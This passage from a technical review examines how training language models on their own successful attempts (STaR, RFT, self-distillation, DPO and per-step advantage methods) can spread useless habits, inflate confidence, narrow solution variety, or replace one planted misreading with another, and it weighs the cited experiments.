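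The researchers then trained the network on its own games. A measure of its false certainty fell from 1.39 to 0.18, while its rate of finding the code hardly changed, from 16.3% to 17.1%. This suggests that the false belief was largely separate from the network's skill at the game. The researchers present training on a model's own output as the cure, but in this experiment they kept the failed games and labelled them as failures. If they had kept only the successful games, every game in the new training set would again have ended with the success marker.

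Like Brun and Sun, they prove that repeated success conditioning leads to an optimal policy, so training only on successful attempts can be enough to learn the right actions. But they also show that the policies from early rounds can be too cautious. In one example, a player chooses diamonds or hearts three times. Choosing diamonds every time always wins, starting with hearts wins half the time, and starting with diamonds but later choosing hearts always loses. Among random players, two thirds of the winners start with hearts, because most players who start with diamonds later choose hearts and lose. A policy trained to imitate the winners also starts with hearts two thirds of the time, although it would never choose hearts after starting with diamonds. It wins 67% of its games, up from 37.5% for the random players. A second round of training raises this to 75%.

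### Explanations written with the answer in view

STaR's second pass, called rationalization, deliberately introduces hidden information. The model sees the correct answer while writing its reasoning, like the expert who knows which box holds the prize, but not while training on that reasoning.

When the model can see the answer, both sound and unsound reasoning reach it, so the outcome check no longer favours sound reasoning. Rationalization can also teach the model to skip useful work. Suppose the model from the last example checks its guess in only one attempt in ten when it can see the answer, because it has no need to check. A model trained only on these attempts would also check one time in ten, but without the answer, its guesses would again be right only half the time. It would succeed 54% of the time, down from 70% before training. Training on the successful attempts made without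 the answer would have raised the rate to 76%.

Developers still use rationalization. Khanna, Nandan and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity Detection Classification with Reasoning-enabled Language Models*, trained a model to classify security alerts as malicious or benign. The first rationalizations often revealed the hint with statements that the answer had been provided and must therefore be correct. The researchers then wrote a more detailed prompt and used another language model to keep only explanations that read like independent analysis. This removes the visible sign of the hint, but the known answer could still have guided every step of the explanation. Self-training as a whole raised accuracy on held-out alerts from 72.0% to 81.7%, so any harm from rationalization did not outweigh the benefits. The experiment did not measure how much rationalization contributed.

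A more specific worry is that a writer who knows the answer has no reason to express doubt. The closest evidence comes from self-distillation, in which one copy of the model, the teacher, sees extra information, such as a worked solution, and guides the training of another copy, the student, which doesn't see it. Unlike in rationalization, the student writes the attempts itself. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026) finds that this training can suppress expressions of uncertainty, and warns of wrong answers given with unwarranted confidence. *Geometric Self-Distillation for Reasoning Generalization* (2026) attributes the effect to the difference in what the two copies can see. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review, says that a teacher that already knows the answer "stops hesitating", and describes experiments in which giving the teacher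 such information reduced the scores of reasoning models by up to 17% in relative terms.

The loss can occur even when the teacher is stronger than the student. In *Privileged Teachers Were Never About Teaching Knowledge* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter model taught a 1.7-billion-parameter one. Showing the teacher the reference solutions lowered the student's average score from 53.6% to 51.2%, and its scores fell on six of seven tests.

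Expressions of doubt seem to help models solve problems. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) fine-tuned four models on 800 of their own solutions, generated with expressions of doubt suppressed. All four did worse on AIME 2024. The strongest model's score fell from 50% to 30%, a difference of only six problems on a 30-problem test.

Ordinary filtering doesn't necessarily have this effect. If doubt leads a model to check its work and checking helps, filtering makes doubt more common, just as it made checking more common in the example above.

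### Confidence after filtered training

Yeom and colleagues argue that STaR makes models overconfident because a model that trains only on correct solutions never learns what separates correct from incorrect reasoning. They ran three rounds of STaR on MATH with six models. After each answer, they asked the model whether the answer was correct and used the probability of "yes" as its confidence.

They measured calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy after grouping answers by confidence. They also measured discrimination, the probability that a right answer receives higher confidence than a wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Their method, EpiCaR, trains the model on the correct solutions, as STaR does, but also trains it to label its correct attempts "yes" and its failed ones "no".

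| Model | Calibration error at start | After STaR | After EpiCaR | Discrimination at start | After STaR | After EpiCaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-1B | 0.841 | 0.838 | 0.871 | 0.525 | 0.491 | 0.573 |
| Llama-3-3B | 0.376 | 0.382 | 0.108 | 0.555 | 0.562 | 0.568 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.496 | 0.494 | 0.415 | 0.544 | 0.570 | 0.595 |
| Qwen-3-1.7B | 0.101 | 0.124 | 0.297 | 0.408 | 0.430 | 0.637 |
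| Qwen-3-4B | 0.093 | 0.273 | 0.137 | 0.676 | 0.765 | 0.835 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 0.196 | 0.179 | 0.131 | 0.727 | 0.710 | 0.797 |

These results don't fully support the paper's claim that STaR substantially worsens calibration. STaR sharply increased the calibration error of only one model, Qwen-3-4B, and barely changed it in the others. On GSM8K, which was not used in training, the same model's error fell from 0.364 to 0.099. STaR also improved discrimination on MATH in four of the six models. It hardly changed the accuracy of the Llama models, so the experiment may have been too mild to reveal much.

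The case for using failures is stronger. EpiCaR gave better discrimination than STaR in all six models, though it worsened calibration error in the two smallest. If a model learned to judge its own answers from kept attempts alone, every training label would be "yes".

Other experiments did find growing overconfidence, but selection may not be the main cause. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) reports that overconfidence grew over successive rounds of three self-improvement methods, and that recalibrating the model afterwards removed most of the error. Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026), in *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, found overconfidence without a success filter. Over five rounds, they trained a small Qwen model on all its own answers to 3,000 trivia questions, right or wrong. Its accuracy on a separate test hardly changed, but its confidence rose by about five percentage points relative to its accuracy.

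Sumit and colleagues attribute most of the increase in confidence to training on each answer twice, and the rest to a common sampling setting that excludes unlikely words. Without these two practices, training a model on its own samples should not change its confidence on average. In a single run with neither practice, the variety of the model's output stayed level. STaR and RFT often use similar settings, so testing how selecting successful attempts affects confidence requires a control trained on unfiltered samples with the same settings.

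Training on correct attempts can accompany better calibration. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) describes a Qwen model whose confidence had become unreliable after reinforcement learning. Researchers fine-tuned it on its own correct reasoning about mathematics and trivia questions, and its calibration recovered. However, the training also included exercises in judging answers, so the correct attempts may not explain the recovery.

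After self-training and reinforcement learning, Khanna and colleagues' model assigned near-certain probability to every label, because its reasoning had already reached a conclusion. They used a separate model to judge whether each label was right, and trained it on both correct and incorrect attempts. With this second model, the system could identify 64.8% of benign alerts at its strictest confidence setting, compared with 21.8% for a model trained to give labels without reasoning.

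### When these problems disappear

If each step has only one possible consequence, V(s') equals Q(s,a) and the kept runs describe the environment accurately. Repeating the steps of a successful run then succeeds again, so imitation can't teach a risky action that succeeded by luck, and a high threshold can't favour actions with more variable outcomes.

What the learner can see must determine the result. The prize is in one box before anyone chooses, but to a model that can't see inside, the result is still chance. Ortega and colleagues show that self-delusion disappears when no hidden fact affects both the actions and their results, and becomes negligible when the model's observations reveal nearly everything relevant. Rationalization violates this condition by design, because it produces reasoning using a hint that the learner doesn't see. Sampling without the hint meets the condition but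 leaves out the problems the model can't yet solve.

Writing a solution to a mathematics problem meets both conditions in theory, because each step only adds text and the problem determines the answer. A model that fit the data exactly would therefore learn which guess is right for each problem. But a real model that can't work out the answer is in much the same position as the player with the two boxes. It may learn only that guesses like this one turn out to be right, and apply that to new problems. Agents that rely on search engines, live services or other people often meet neither condition.

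The overconfidence that Sumit and colleagues found would remain without luck or hidden information, because training twice on the same answer raises confidence even when nothing is hidden.

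## Whether the model learns the right rule beyond the kept cases

Filtering also determines which problems the model trains on. Even if every kept solution is sound and none was reached by luck, the kept problems may not be enough to tell which of several rules is right. If two rules give the same answer on all of these problems, a low training loss doesn't show which one the model has learned.

### A useless habit that spreads

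Suppose a model often skips checking that the units in a problem match. The units always match in the training problems, so skipping the check doesn't affect success. Half of the problems are easy and half are hard. The model skips the check on 80% of the easy problems and 20% of the hard ones, and it solves 90% of the easy problems and 10% of the hard ones.

| Problems | Attempts | With the habit | Kept | Kept with the habit |
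|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 500 | 400 (80%) | 450 | 360 (80%) |
| Hard | 500 | 100 (20%) | 50 | 10 (20%) |
| All | 1,000 | 500 (50%) | 500 | 370 (74%) |

Filtering raises the habit's overall share from 50% to 74% only because the habit is more common on problems that the model can solve. Its share within each kind of problem stays the same.

If the model fit the kept attempts exactly, filtering would do no harm here, because the model can see the problem and would still skip the check 80% of the time on easy problems and 20% on hard ones. But filtering weakens the evidence that the skipping rate depends on difficulty. Compared with an exact fit, a model that skipped the check at the same rate on all problems would have a loss 0.19 higher per attempt on the unfiltered attempts, but only 0.07 higher on the kept ones, because only a tenth of those come from hard problems.

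Suppose the model does learn to skip the check 74% of the time everywhere, including on hard problems in which the units don't match. If it solves 50% of these with the check and 10% without, its success rate on them falls from 42% to 20%. Further rounds would not make this worse. Once the model skips the check equally often on easy and hard problems, skipping is no longer correlated with difficulty, and filtering leaves the skip rate at 74%.

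There is evidence that habits learned on some problems carry over to others. Song, Kempe and Munos (2025), in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, trained two models on mathematics by reinforcement learning that rewarded right answers. Problems that a model had never solved gave it no signal about which answers to prefer, yet it gave fewer distinct answers to them than the original model did in the same number of attempts. Its answers to these problems would not have changed if it had learned each problem separately, so the narrowing had spread from the problems it could solve.

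### Equal quotas per problem

One remedy is to keep the same number of solutions for every problem. If the developers sample 100 attempts per problem and keep one correct solution, nearly every hard problem contributes one, and the habit's share returns to 50%. With fewer attempts, many hard problems have no correct solution to keep, so the share is 56% with ten attempts per problem and 65% with four.

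Without a quota, real training sets can be very uneven. In *AdaSTaR*, Koh, Oh and colleagues (2025) ran STaR on a set of science questions and counted how often each problem entered training. Over ten rounds, hard problems entered once or twice and easy ones 10 to 13 times. Across six datasets, 72.4% of the least-trained quarter of problems were still in that quarter three rounds later, and 91.2% of the most-trained quarter were still in theirs.

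Koh and colleagues tried choosing the problems that the model had gone longest without attempting, breaking ties in favor of those it had solved least often. This evened out the training but lowered average accuracy on six tests from 75.9% to 68.3%. Nearly all of the drop came from one test of causal reasoning, where accuracy fell from 94.2% to 52.4%. The average on the other five fell by 0.7 points. Several other versions of STaR also ended near 53% on the causal test, so that run may simply have failed to start improving.

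The researchers then added a curriculum, which returns to easier problems more often while the model is weak. Average accuracy rose to 77.8%, and training stayed almost as balanced as before. Khanna and colleagues built on the same scheme to train their security alert classifier. Over 25 rounds, the share of alerts it got wrong in all eight attempts fell from 39.5% to 5.4%, though it's impossible to tell from this figure alone how much the balancing contributed.

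Balancing can add more flawed reasoning to the training data, because correct answers to hard problems more often rest on it. When Koh and colleagues favoured hard problems without the curriculum, GPT-4o found 9% more false positives among the kept solutions. Their experiments also measured accuracy, not the spread of irrelevant habits, so they support balanced sampling as a way to train but don't show how much it reduces the pooling effect.

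### Replacing one false rule with another

Balancing problems by difficulty doesn't help if the training set lacks the cases that would distinguish the right rule from a wrong one. *When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?* (Chauhan, Rajput and Kosaraju, 2026) reports an example in a model that writes its own training tasks.

They first fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base, a small language model, on examples that taught it two misreadings. It learned to read "at most n" as "less than n", and to count "the k-th smallest" from zero, so it read "the third smallest" as the fourth smallest. They then ran a loop to see whether the model would unlearn them.

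1. The model writes a task. This consists of a one-sentence specification, a program that implements it and one set of inputs.
2. A program supplies the answer key by computing the output for those inputs.
3. The model sees the specification and the inputs but not the program, and predicts the output eight times.
4. The filter keeps the task if between one and seven of the eight predictions match the key, with up to two matching solutions per task.
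5. The researchers fine-tune the model on the kept solutions, and the new model starts the next round.

The study compared two main sources for the key. One was the program the model had written for the task. The other was a program written from the same specification by a version of the model from before it acquired the misreadings. A control version of the model was trained only on other topics.

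The table covers four runs with the "at most" misreading, two with a strong version and two with a weaker one. The lists in the test items included the limit itself, so the two readings gave different answers. The last two columns show how often the model counted too many values on neighbouring items, where the list did not include the limit and both readings gave the right answer.

| Run | Right on test items, at start | After 3 rounds, own key | After 3 rounds, independent key | Too high on neighbouring items, at start | After 3 rounds, independent key |
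|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, first | 3% | 0% | 58% | 7% | 38% |
| Strong, second | 3% | 1% | 28% | 6% | 24% |
| Weak, first | 5% | 2% | 23% | 1% | 24% |
| Weak, second | 5% | 3% | 29% | 1% | 18% |

The model's own programs could not correct its misreading. Chauhan and colleagues audited three rounds and found that the key from these programs matched the misreading on all 1,302 tasks they could check. They call this close to true by construction, since planting the misreading had taught the model to write such programs. The independent key raised the share of right answers in all four runs, reaching 88% in the one run they continued for six rounds. They regard this as an upper limit on what an independent key can do, because they knew in advance that its author didn't share the error.

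A correct key was not enough to fix the other misreading, "k-th smallest", because the model made it on practically every attempt, and tasks that the model almost always gets wrong rarely pass the filter. If the model gives the right answer with probability p on each attempt, a task passes with probability 1 − (1 − p)⁸ − p⁸, which is 7.7% when p is 1% and 0.8% when p is 0.1%. In the first round of one strong run, the independent key was right on 395 of 428 such tasks, but only one task passed. After six rounds, the model still gave the misread answer 96% of the time.

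In a later run, the rate of that misreading did fall, to 61%. It began to fall after the model had trained on only eight such tasks, and the researchers don't know why. Plain outcome filtering has the same lower limit.

### The new rule and where it may have come from

On neighbouring items, the model often counted a value just above the limit, such as a 17 when asked to count the prices that are at most 16 in a list without a 16. After three rounds of the first strong run, it overcounted on 78% of attempts when the next value was one above the limit, and on 26% when that value was three or more above. It never overcounted when the list had no value above the limit, so it had not just learned to add one. Under the other two versions of the loop, the overcount rate stayed at or below 7%.

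In the six-round run, right answers on the items that expose the old misreading rose to 88%, but the number of neighbouring items on which the model's most likely answer was right fell from 37 of 50 at the start to 23. A test containing only the items that expose the misreading would not have shown this drop.

Chauhan and colleagues give three possible causes. The first is that the training tasks were one-sided. Only 4 of the 10,924 "at most" tasks written in the runs with an independent key had a list that did not contain the limit, n. In every other task, the correction meant also counting the value equal to n. A model could fit all of these by counting every value up to n, or by counting up to the first value at or above n. The two rules give different counts only on the neighbouring items.

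The second is faulty reasoning in the kept solutions. Of the 840 that the researchers could parse, 241 (29%) began by stating the misreading, and 95 (11%) listed a value above the limit but still reached the right count. One solution listed 7, 1, 13 and 7 as the values below 9 and counted four. The count was right because the wrongly included 13 made up for the 9 that the misreading leaves out.

Keeping only right answers makes such pairs of errors look common. Before the loop began, the strongly misled model overcounted on about 7% of attempts at neighbouring items, yet 13 of its 21 right answers on test items listed a value above the limit. A model that misreads the limit can still reach the right answer by making a second mistake. The filter therefore favours that mistake, just as it linked the cue to the missing method in the first programming example.

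The third possibility is that the original planting caused the problem. All of its "at most" examples also had the limit in the list, so the model may have learned from the start that the limit is always in the list.

The data can't separate these causes, but one detail suggests that copying faulty solutions is not the only one. After three rounds of the first strong run, only 16 of 467 right answers on test items listed a value above the limit, while overcounts on neighbouring items had reached 38%. The model usually stopped at the limit when the limit was in the list, and often went on to the next value when it was not. A rule of counting up to the first value at or above n would produce this pattern. Faulty solutions could still have started the model towards this rule in the early rounds.

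Similar wrong rules sometimes appeared after training corrected false beliefs that the researchers had not planted. Python rounds a number ending in .5 to the nearest even integer, so 54.5 becomes 54, but the original model rounded such numbers away from zero on 61% of attempts at the test items. Training with answer keys from executed programs cut this to 4% in both repeats. In one repeat but not the other, the model also wrongly rounded numbers such as 55.5 down more often, on 22% of attempts instead of 6%. A wrong rule about remainders appeared in both repeats, but in one of them it also appeared, less often, in a control that never trained on the relevant cases.

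The obvious remedy is to train on neighbouring items, so the researchers tried to get the model to write tasks that left the limit out of the list. None of the 2,061 checkable tasks did. The model often put the request into the specification instead, for example by stating that "the cap itself does not count". A correct program for that specification gives the same answer as the misreading, so the independent key now matched the misreading. The model from before the planting left the limit out in 27% of its tasks, so the planting caused the complete absence of such cases. But that earlier model also rewrote specifications in this way.

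The experiments therefore did not test whether real neighbouring items would remove the new rule. They also did not test a key from an unrelated model, whose errors nobody would know in advance. They used one small model and fine-tuning on kept solutions, not reinforcement learning, and each main condition had only two repeats.

They also don't isolate the effect of the filter, because the model wrote almost no neighbouring items for it to remove. The filter drops every task that the model solves eight times out of eight, and the old belief gets neighbouring items right by definition, so the filter might remove many of them in another loop. Chauhan and colleagues did not measure how often this happened. A filter that discards only failures would keep those items.

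### Why common solutions gain most

When the kept data fits several rules or several ways of solving a problem, the model's earlier preferences help decide which one it ends up with. Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning*, identify two biases towards the solutions a model already prefers. They analyse training that maximizes reward minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. Its exact result is

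π(τ) ∝ π0(τ) · exp(r(τ)/β),

where τ is a trajectory, r is its reward and β is the strength of the penalty. With a reward of 1 for every correct solution, all of them grow by the same factor. The gain in probability is therefore proportional to the starting probability.

Suppose a model solves a problem one way in 40% of its attempts, another way in 4%, and fails in the rest. As the penalty becomes very weak, the result approaches success conditioning, which raises the two shares to 91% and 9%. The common solution gains 51 percentage points and the rare one gains 5, but the common solution is still ten times as frequent as the rare one.

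The second bias comes from limited sampling. A correct solution missing from the sample gets an estimated reward of zero and loses probability. In 16 attempts, the common solution is almost certain to appear, while the rare one has only a 48% chance.

Repeated rounds of this training steadily reduce the variety of solutions. If a model fits N kept solutions to a problem exactly, two solutions drawn from the new model can differ only if they copy different kept ones. The chance that they differ is therefore multiplied, on average, by 1 − 1/N each round. With four kept solutions, it falls to about a third of its original value after four rounds. *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar, 2026) derives the same kind of random drift for GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method. Equally good solutions disappear by chance until one or a few remain.

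An incidental habit drifts along with the solutions that contain it. If 90% of the correct solutions to a problem contain the habit and it has no effect on success, drift has a 90% chance of ending with the habit in every solution and a 10% chance of ending with it in none. Once every solution contains the habit, the model's later attempts include no successes without it, so nothing in the data shows that it is unnecessary. Drift alone is slow to change how common a habit is across thousands of problems, because N is then in effect much larger. The uneven mix of easy and hard problems can change it much faster.

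For STaR, Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar predict a quicker collapse in which the most common correct solution takes over. If pa and pb are the probabilities of two correct solutions and ρ is the overall success rate, the logarithm of pa/pb grows at the rate (pa − pb)/ρ. This result depends on their assumption that more common correct solutions get higher scores. Exact success conditioning multiplies both probabilities by the same factor, so their ratio doesn't change.

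Incomplete training can produce a similar effect, though. In a simple model with one adjustable score per solution, fine-tuning moves each score at a rate equal to the solution's share of the kept data minus its current probability. In the example, the common solution's score starts rising at 0.51 and the rare one's at 0.05, so the ratio of their probabilities at first climbs above ten to one. It returns to ten to one only if training continues until the fit is exact. Developers who stop early and sample again carry the common solution's extra lead into the next round.

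Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, prove that when the same kind of model is trained directly on reward, the logarithm of pa/pb grows at the rate pa·Aa − pb·Ab, where Aa and Ab are the two solutions' advantages. Two correct solutions have the same advantage, 1 − ρ, so the ratio shifts further toward the more common one, though more slowly as the success rate approaches 100%. This training has no fixed target that would restore the ratio.

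Measurements consistently show that variety falls, but most come from reinforcement learning, which also trains on failures. Gai and colleagues compared a model before and after reinforcement learning, counting a problem as solved if any attempt was right. The trained model was 9.5 points ahead with one attempt per problem and 5.1 points ahead with 1,024, but 3.8 points behind with 8,192. When they increased the reward for correct solutions the model rarely produced and the penalty for unlikely failures, the trained model stayed ahead at every number of attempts tested.

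d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, used problems with many right answers and a program that tells them apart. Reinforcement learning reduced the variety of a 3-billion-parameter model's correct solutions in 14 of 15 comparisons. On one set of 128 Python tasks, the number that the model solved in more than one way fell from 73 to as few as 22. Leading models are also narrow. GPT-5.6 Sol coloured graphs correctly in all of its 1,024 attempts, but eight attempts at the same graph produced an average of only 1.16 different colourings.

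The proposed remedy sets a quota per solution instead of per problem. It stores the first example of each distinct correct solution and trains on all the stored examples equally, alongside the usual reinforcement learning. This raised both accuracy and variety. It would do less against an incidental habit of wording, because the program that checks whether solutions are distinct ignores wording. If the first example of every solution contains the habit, training will continue to reinforce it.

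## Whether training on failures removes the false connections

Without the failures, a helpful step looks the same in the training data as one that the model takes in nearly every attempt. Both are common among the successes, but only the helpful step is rarer among the failures.

This comparison has an exact form. Let π− be the distribution of next steps in failed attempts. Subtracting Sarangi and Sinha's formula for π− from the one for π+ gives

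π+(a|s) − π−(a|s) = π0(a|s) · A(s,a) / (V(s) · (1 − V(s))).

A step that is equally common in successes and failures has an advantage of zero, so it doesn't explain why some attempts succeeded and others failed. The harmful step in the earlier example appears in 17.6% of successes and 56% of failures, which clearly shows that it is harmful.

The formula compares attempts that have reached the same point, because comparing attempts from different points can make a useless step look valuable. In the earlier example, skipping the unit check is useless, but it appears in 74% of all successes and only 26% of all failures because it is more common on easy problems. Among problems of the same difficulty, it is equally common in successes and failures. Training on failures removes the false connection only if each success is compared with failures on the same problem.

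### Why comparing whole attempts is crude

A common way to train on such comparisons is direct preference optimization (DPO). Each training example pairs a preferred answer y⁺ with a rejected answer y⁻ to the same problem, and training minimizes

−log σ(β · [log(π(y⁺)/π0(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻)/π0(y⁻))]),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) and β controls how closely the model stays to its starting point. This makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one.

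If y⁺ is a whole successful attempt and y⁻ is a whole failed one, the loss favours every step of the success, including useless ones, and penalizes every step of the failure, including sound ones. Most reinforcement learning methods for language models share this weakness, according to the review *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026).

With enough data, these errors can average out. Suppose a useless step appears in 20% of attempts, whether they succeed or fail. In 16% of random pairs, only the success contains the step, and in another 16%, only the failure does, so training favors the step about as often as it penalizes it. But with a few pairs per problem, a large model may memorize which answer was preferred for each problem, and then the balance across problems does little to prevent the errors.

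### Finding the step that went wrong

Setlur and colleagues instead estimate the value of each step. Their method works as follows.

1. A fine-tuned model writes eight wrong solutions to each problem.
2. From each step of a wrong solution, the model writes new continuations, and a program checks their answers. This gives an estimate of Q, the chance of success after that step.
3. The researchers find the first step with the lowest Q, which they call the "first pit". The model rarely recovers from it.
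4. They cut the solution off after that step and use it as the rejected answer, with a correct solution to the same problem as the preferred one.
5. They train the model on these pairs with DPO.

A step's advantage is its Q minus the Q of the step before it, because adding text to a solution has only one possible result. In the problem about Betty's wallet, the pointless doubling had a low estimated advantage even though the solution ended correctly. The method described so far would not use this, because it examines only wrong solutions. A fuller version also finds low-Q steps in correct solutions and uses the text up to such a step as a rejected answer. This version had a lower error rate on MATH at every data size tested.

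In these estimates, a step counts as recoverable if any of five continuations from it succeeds. This reduces the noise, but it makes the test much better at finding fatal mistakes than detours that only sometimes cause failure. If a single continuation from a step has a 50% chance of success, the step passes 97% of the time. At a 5% chance, it still passes 23% of the time.

### The link to reinforcement learning

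The theory behind the method uses pairs that differ in a single step. Take two possible next steps after the same partial solution, with advantages A₁ and A₂, and label the first one preferred with probability σ(A₁ − A₂). Setlur and colleagues prove that DPO on such pairs has the same optimum as advantage-weighted reinforcement learning, which maximizes the average of

Σᵢ log π(yᵢ | x, y₍<ᵢ₎) · exp(A(yᵢ)/β).

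The model still imitates its own attempts, but it gives more weight to good steps and less to bad ones. The best policy for this objective gives each step a probability proportional to π0 · exp(A/β).

Exact success conditioning gives a step probability π0 · (1 + A/V), so it also favours steps by their advantage. Success conditioning and advantage weighting both leave the relative odds of equally good steps unchanged, but they differ in how strongly they favour better steps. In the harmful-step example, one round of success conditioning cuts the step's share from 30% to 17.6%, while advantage weighting with β = 0.1 cuts it to 0.8%. Advantage weighting also measures advantages directly, whereas fine-tuning on successes picks them up only through how often each step occurs in the kept data.

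The practical version only approximates the theorem, because its preferred answer is a complete correct solution that usually doesn't begin with the same steps as the rejected answer.

### Eight times the data

Training with this method made a model about as accurate as ordinary fine-tuning on eight times as many problems, whereas RFT matched ordinary fine-tuning on twice as many. If errors fall at the rates seen in the earlier experiments, eight times the data removes about 27% of errors on GSM8K and 10% on MATH.

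The type of comparison mattered a great deal. Ordinary DPO, which paired whole correct and incorrect solutions, did not improve on the fine-tuned model, and adjusting β did not fully prevent a decline. Choosing pairs that differed as much as possible helped somewhat but worked less well than the per-step method. Setlur and colleagues also measured the average Q of the steps each model took. Ordinary DPO raised it only at irrelevant steps, while the per-step method raised it throughout.

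The per-step method also raised the accuracy of the model damaged by bad steps inserted into correct solutions, by more than 6%. This is the most direct evidence that training on failures can undo the harm, but it doesn't prove that the model had relied on those steps as cues and then stopped.

### When the model unlearns a false rule

Small puzzles show more clearly what the model learned. Each puzzle describes a graph in which two paths leave a central node, and the model must give the path to one of the two end points. For example, node 8 leads to 3, 10 and 1 along one path and to 17, 14 and 13 along the other, and the model must get from 8 to 13. The only difficult choice is the first node after 8, which requires tracing the path back from 13, because the model can copy the rest from the description.

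Setlur and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small language model, on 30,000 solved puzzles. It learned to copy the easy nodes and memorized the difficult node in each training puzzle. A model that does this has to guess on new puzzles, so it is right about half the time.

They then switched to the per-step method after 60, 200 or 580 rounds of updates in this training. The two earlier switches sharply reduced the error rate on new puzzles, but switching after 580 rounds worked no better than ordinary fine-tuning. By then the model had memorized the training answers so well that its continuations nearly always succeeded, so the difficult choice no longer stood out.

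Setlur and colleagues conclude from this that unlearning a spurious step requires two conditions. The advantage estimates must be accurate, and the starting model must not have learned the training data so well that spurious steps never lead to failure. If the model always recovers from a spurious step on the training problems, the step will receive a high advantage estimate. Further training then makes the step more common, which raises its estimated value again.

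Every training solution for the puzzle was correct without any filtering for success. The puzzle therefore tests whether the method can remove a memorized shortcut, but it does not measure how often filtering creates one.

### When contrast beats imitation in theory

Sarangi and Sinha ask whether contrast helps even when a model fits unlimited data exactly. They analyse a loss with two parts. One is the usual imitation of successes, with weight λ. The other compares a step a⁺ from a success with a step a⁻ from a failure at the same point, and adds a penalty of

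max(0, δ + log π(a⁻|s) − log π(a⁺|s)).

The penalty disappears once the successful step is at least e^δ times as likely as the failed one, so δ sets the margin. A second version measures both probabilities relative to the original policy, as DPO does.

For tasks with a single decision, they prove that both versions do at least as well as exact success conditioning if λ and δ are large enough. They do strictly better if the actions that can succeed differ in how often they do. When every action sometimes succeeds, the resulting policy is

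π = π+ + (π+ − π−)/λ.

With λ = 5 and a wide margin, the harmful step's share would fall to 9.9%, and the success rate would be 76.0% instead of the 72.9% from success conditioning. A second round of filtering has almost the same effect, cutting the share to 9.7%. The results are similar because, as Sarangi and Sinha show, the combined loss solves Russo's trust-region problem with a larger region, so training on failures lets the policy move further in one round.

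A narrow margin δ can do harm. In this example, if δ is below log(0.8/0.4), or 0.69, the version that uses relative probabilities does worse than success conditioning at any λ. Without the imitation part, the other version can do worse than the original policy. At δ = 0.5, it raises the harmful step's share from 30% to 38% and lowers the success rate from 68% to 65%. This happens because the better step sometimes fails by chance and the worse one sometimes succeeds, which produces misleading pairs that favour the worse step. Once the margin is met, pairs that favour the better step stop having any effect, while the misleading pairs keep raising the worse step's probability.

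Their document search experiments gave broadly similar results. A model that retrieves passages earned an average reward of 0.695 after imitating successes and 0.723 with the best combined loss, starting from its final checkpoint. From an early checkpoint, DPO without imitation lowered the reward from 0.530 to 0.490.

However, the theory can't explain the gains in mathematics. A model that fit its successes exactly would already solve every math problem it had some chance of solving, so contrasting successes with failures couldn't improve it further. The eightfold gain must therefore come from factors the theory leaves out, such as limited data, an inexact fit and generalization to new problems.

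### A task where success-only training always wins

The guarantee over success conditioning fails when there is more than one decision. Sarangi and Sinha construct a task in which success-only training beats the combined loss at every finite λ and every δ. One example of this task, with specific success rates, has three situations.

| Situation | Action 1 | Action 2 | Original chance of action 1 |
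|---|---|---|---|
| u (87% of starts) | succeeds 90% of the time | leads to y | 50% |
| v (13% of starts) | succeeds 70% of the time | succeeds 5% of the time | 50% |
| y | always succeeds | always fails | 10% |

Under the original policy, action 2 at u almost always fails because the policy almost always makes the wrong choice at y. Training on successes fixes the choice at y, which makes action 2 the best option at u, with a success rate of 100%. A contrastive loss with a wide margin pushes the policy further away from action 2 because of failures that would no longer happen. The policy then succeeds more often at v, but the frequencies of u and v are chosen so that it loses more success at u than it gains at v. With a narrow margin, the policy keeps a higher probability of action 2 at both u and v, and it loses more at v than it gains at u.

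The difference can be very small. With λ = 20 and a wide margin, the success rate is 87.58%, compared with 87.62% for success-only training. The example shows that contrast isn't guaranteed to help, but not that it usually does harm. It also shows a weakness of the per-step method, which judges each step by what the current model would do next. Counting the best of five continuations reduces this problem because it gives some credit to steps that a better model could use.

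### Planted correlations

*Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) compares three training methods on data with deliberately misleading patterns. The researchers trained three Llama models with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which imitates only the correct answers, with DPO, and with KTO, which learns from answers labelled good or bad without pairs. The pattern affected either 10% or 90% of the training data. The table shows average accuracy (%) across the three models, with the result for 10% before the arrow and the result for 90% after it.

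| Task and planted pattern | SFT | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths: correct solutions contain a certain word | 55.1 → 56.7 | 77.5 → 78.1 | 80.2 → 80.7 |
| Maths: all answers lie between 1 and 5 | 53.8 → 64.3 | 78.7 → 77.9 | 80.0 → 75.1 |
| Questions on a document: correct answers contain a certain word | 46.6 → 46.9 | 30.5 → 30.7 | 31.1 → 30.6 |
| Questions on a document: correct answers contain a date | 39.9 → 42.3 | 31.1 → 30.2 | 30.4 → 31.7 |
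| Questions on a document: answers come from late in the text | 43.9 → 32.0 | 30.5 → 30.1 | 30.2 → 29.0 |
| Questions on a document: the preferred answer is always "no answer" | 46.5 → 10.8 | 30.9 → 28.4 | 30.7 → 20.0 |
| Writing with a three-word vocabulary | 38.5 → 32.9 | 40.1 → 37.1 | 38.4 → 39.9 |

Most models had near-zero accuracy on two other writing tasks, so we can learn little from them. Shuieh and colleagues conclude that no method is best for every task, since DPO and KTO perform best in mathematics and SFT performs best in most of the document tasks.

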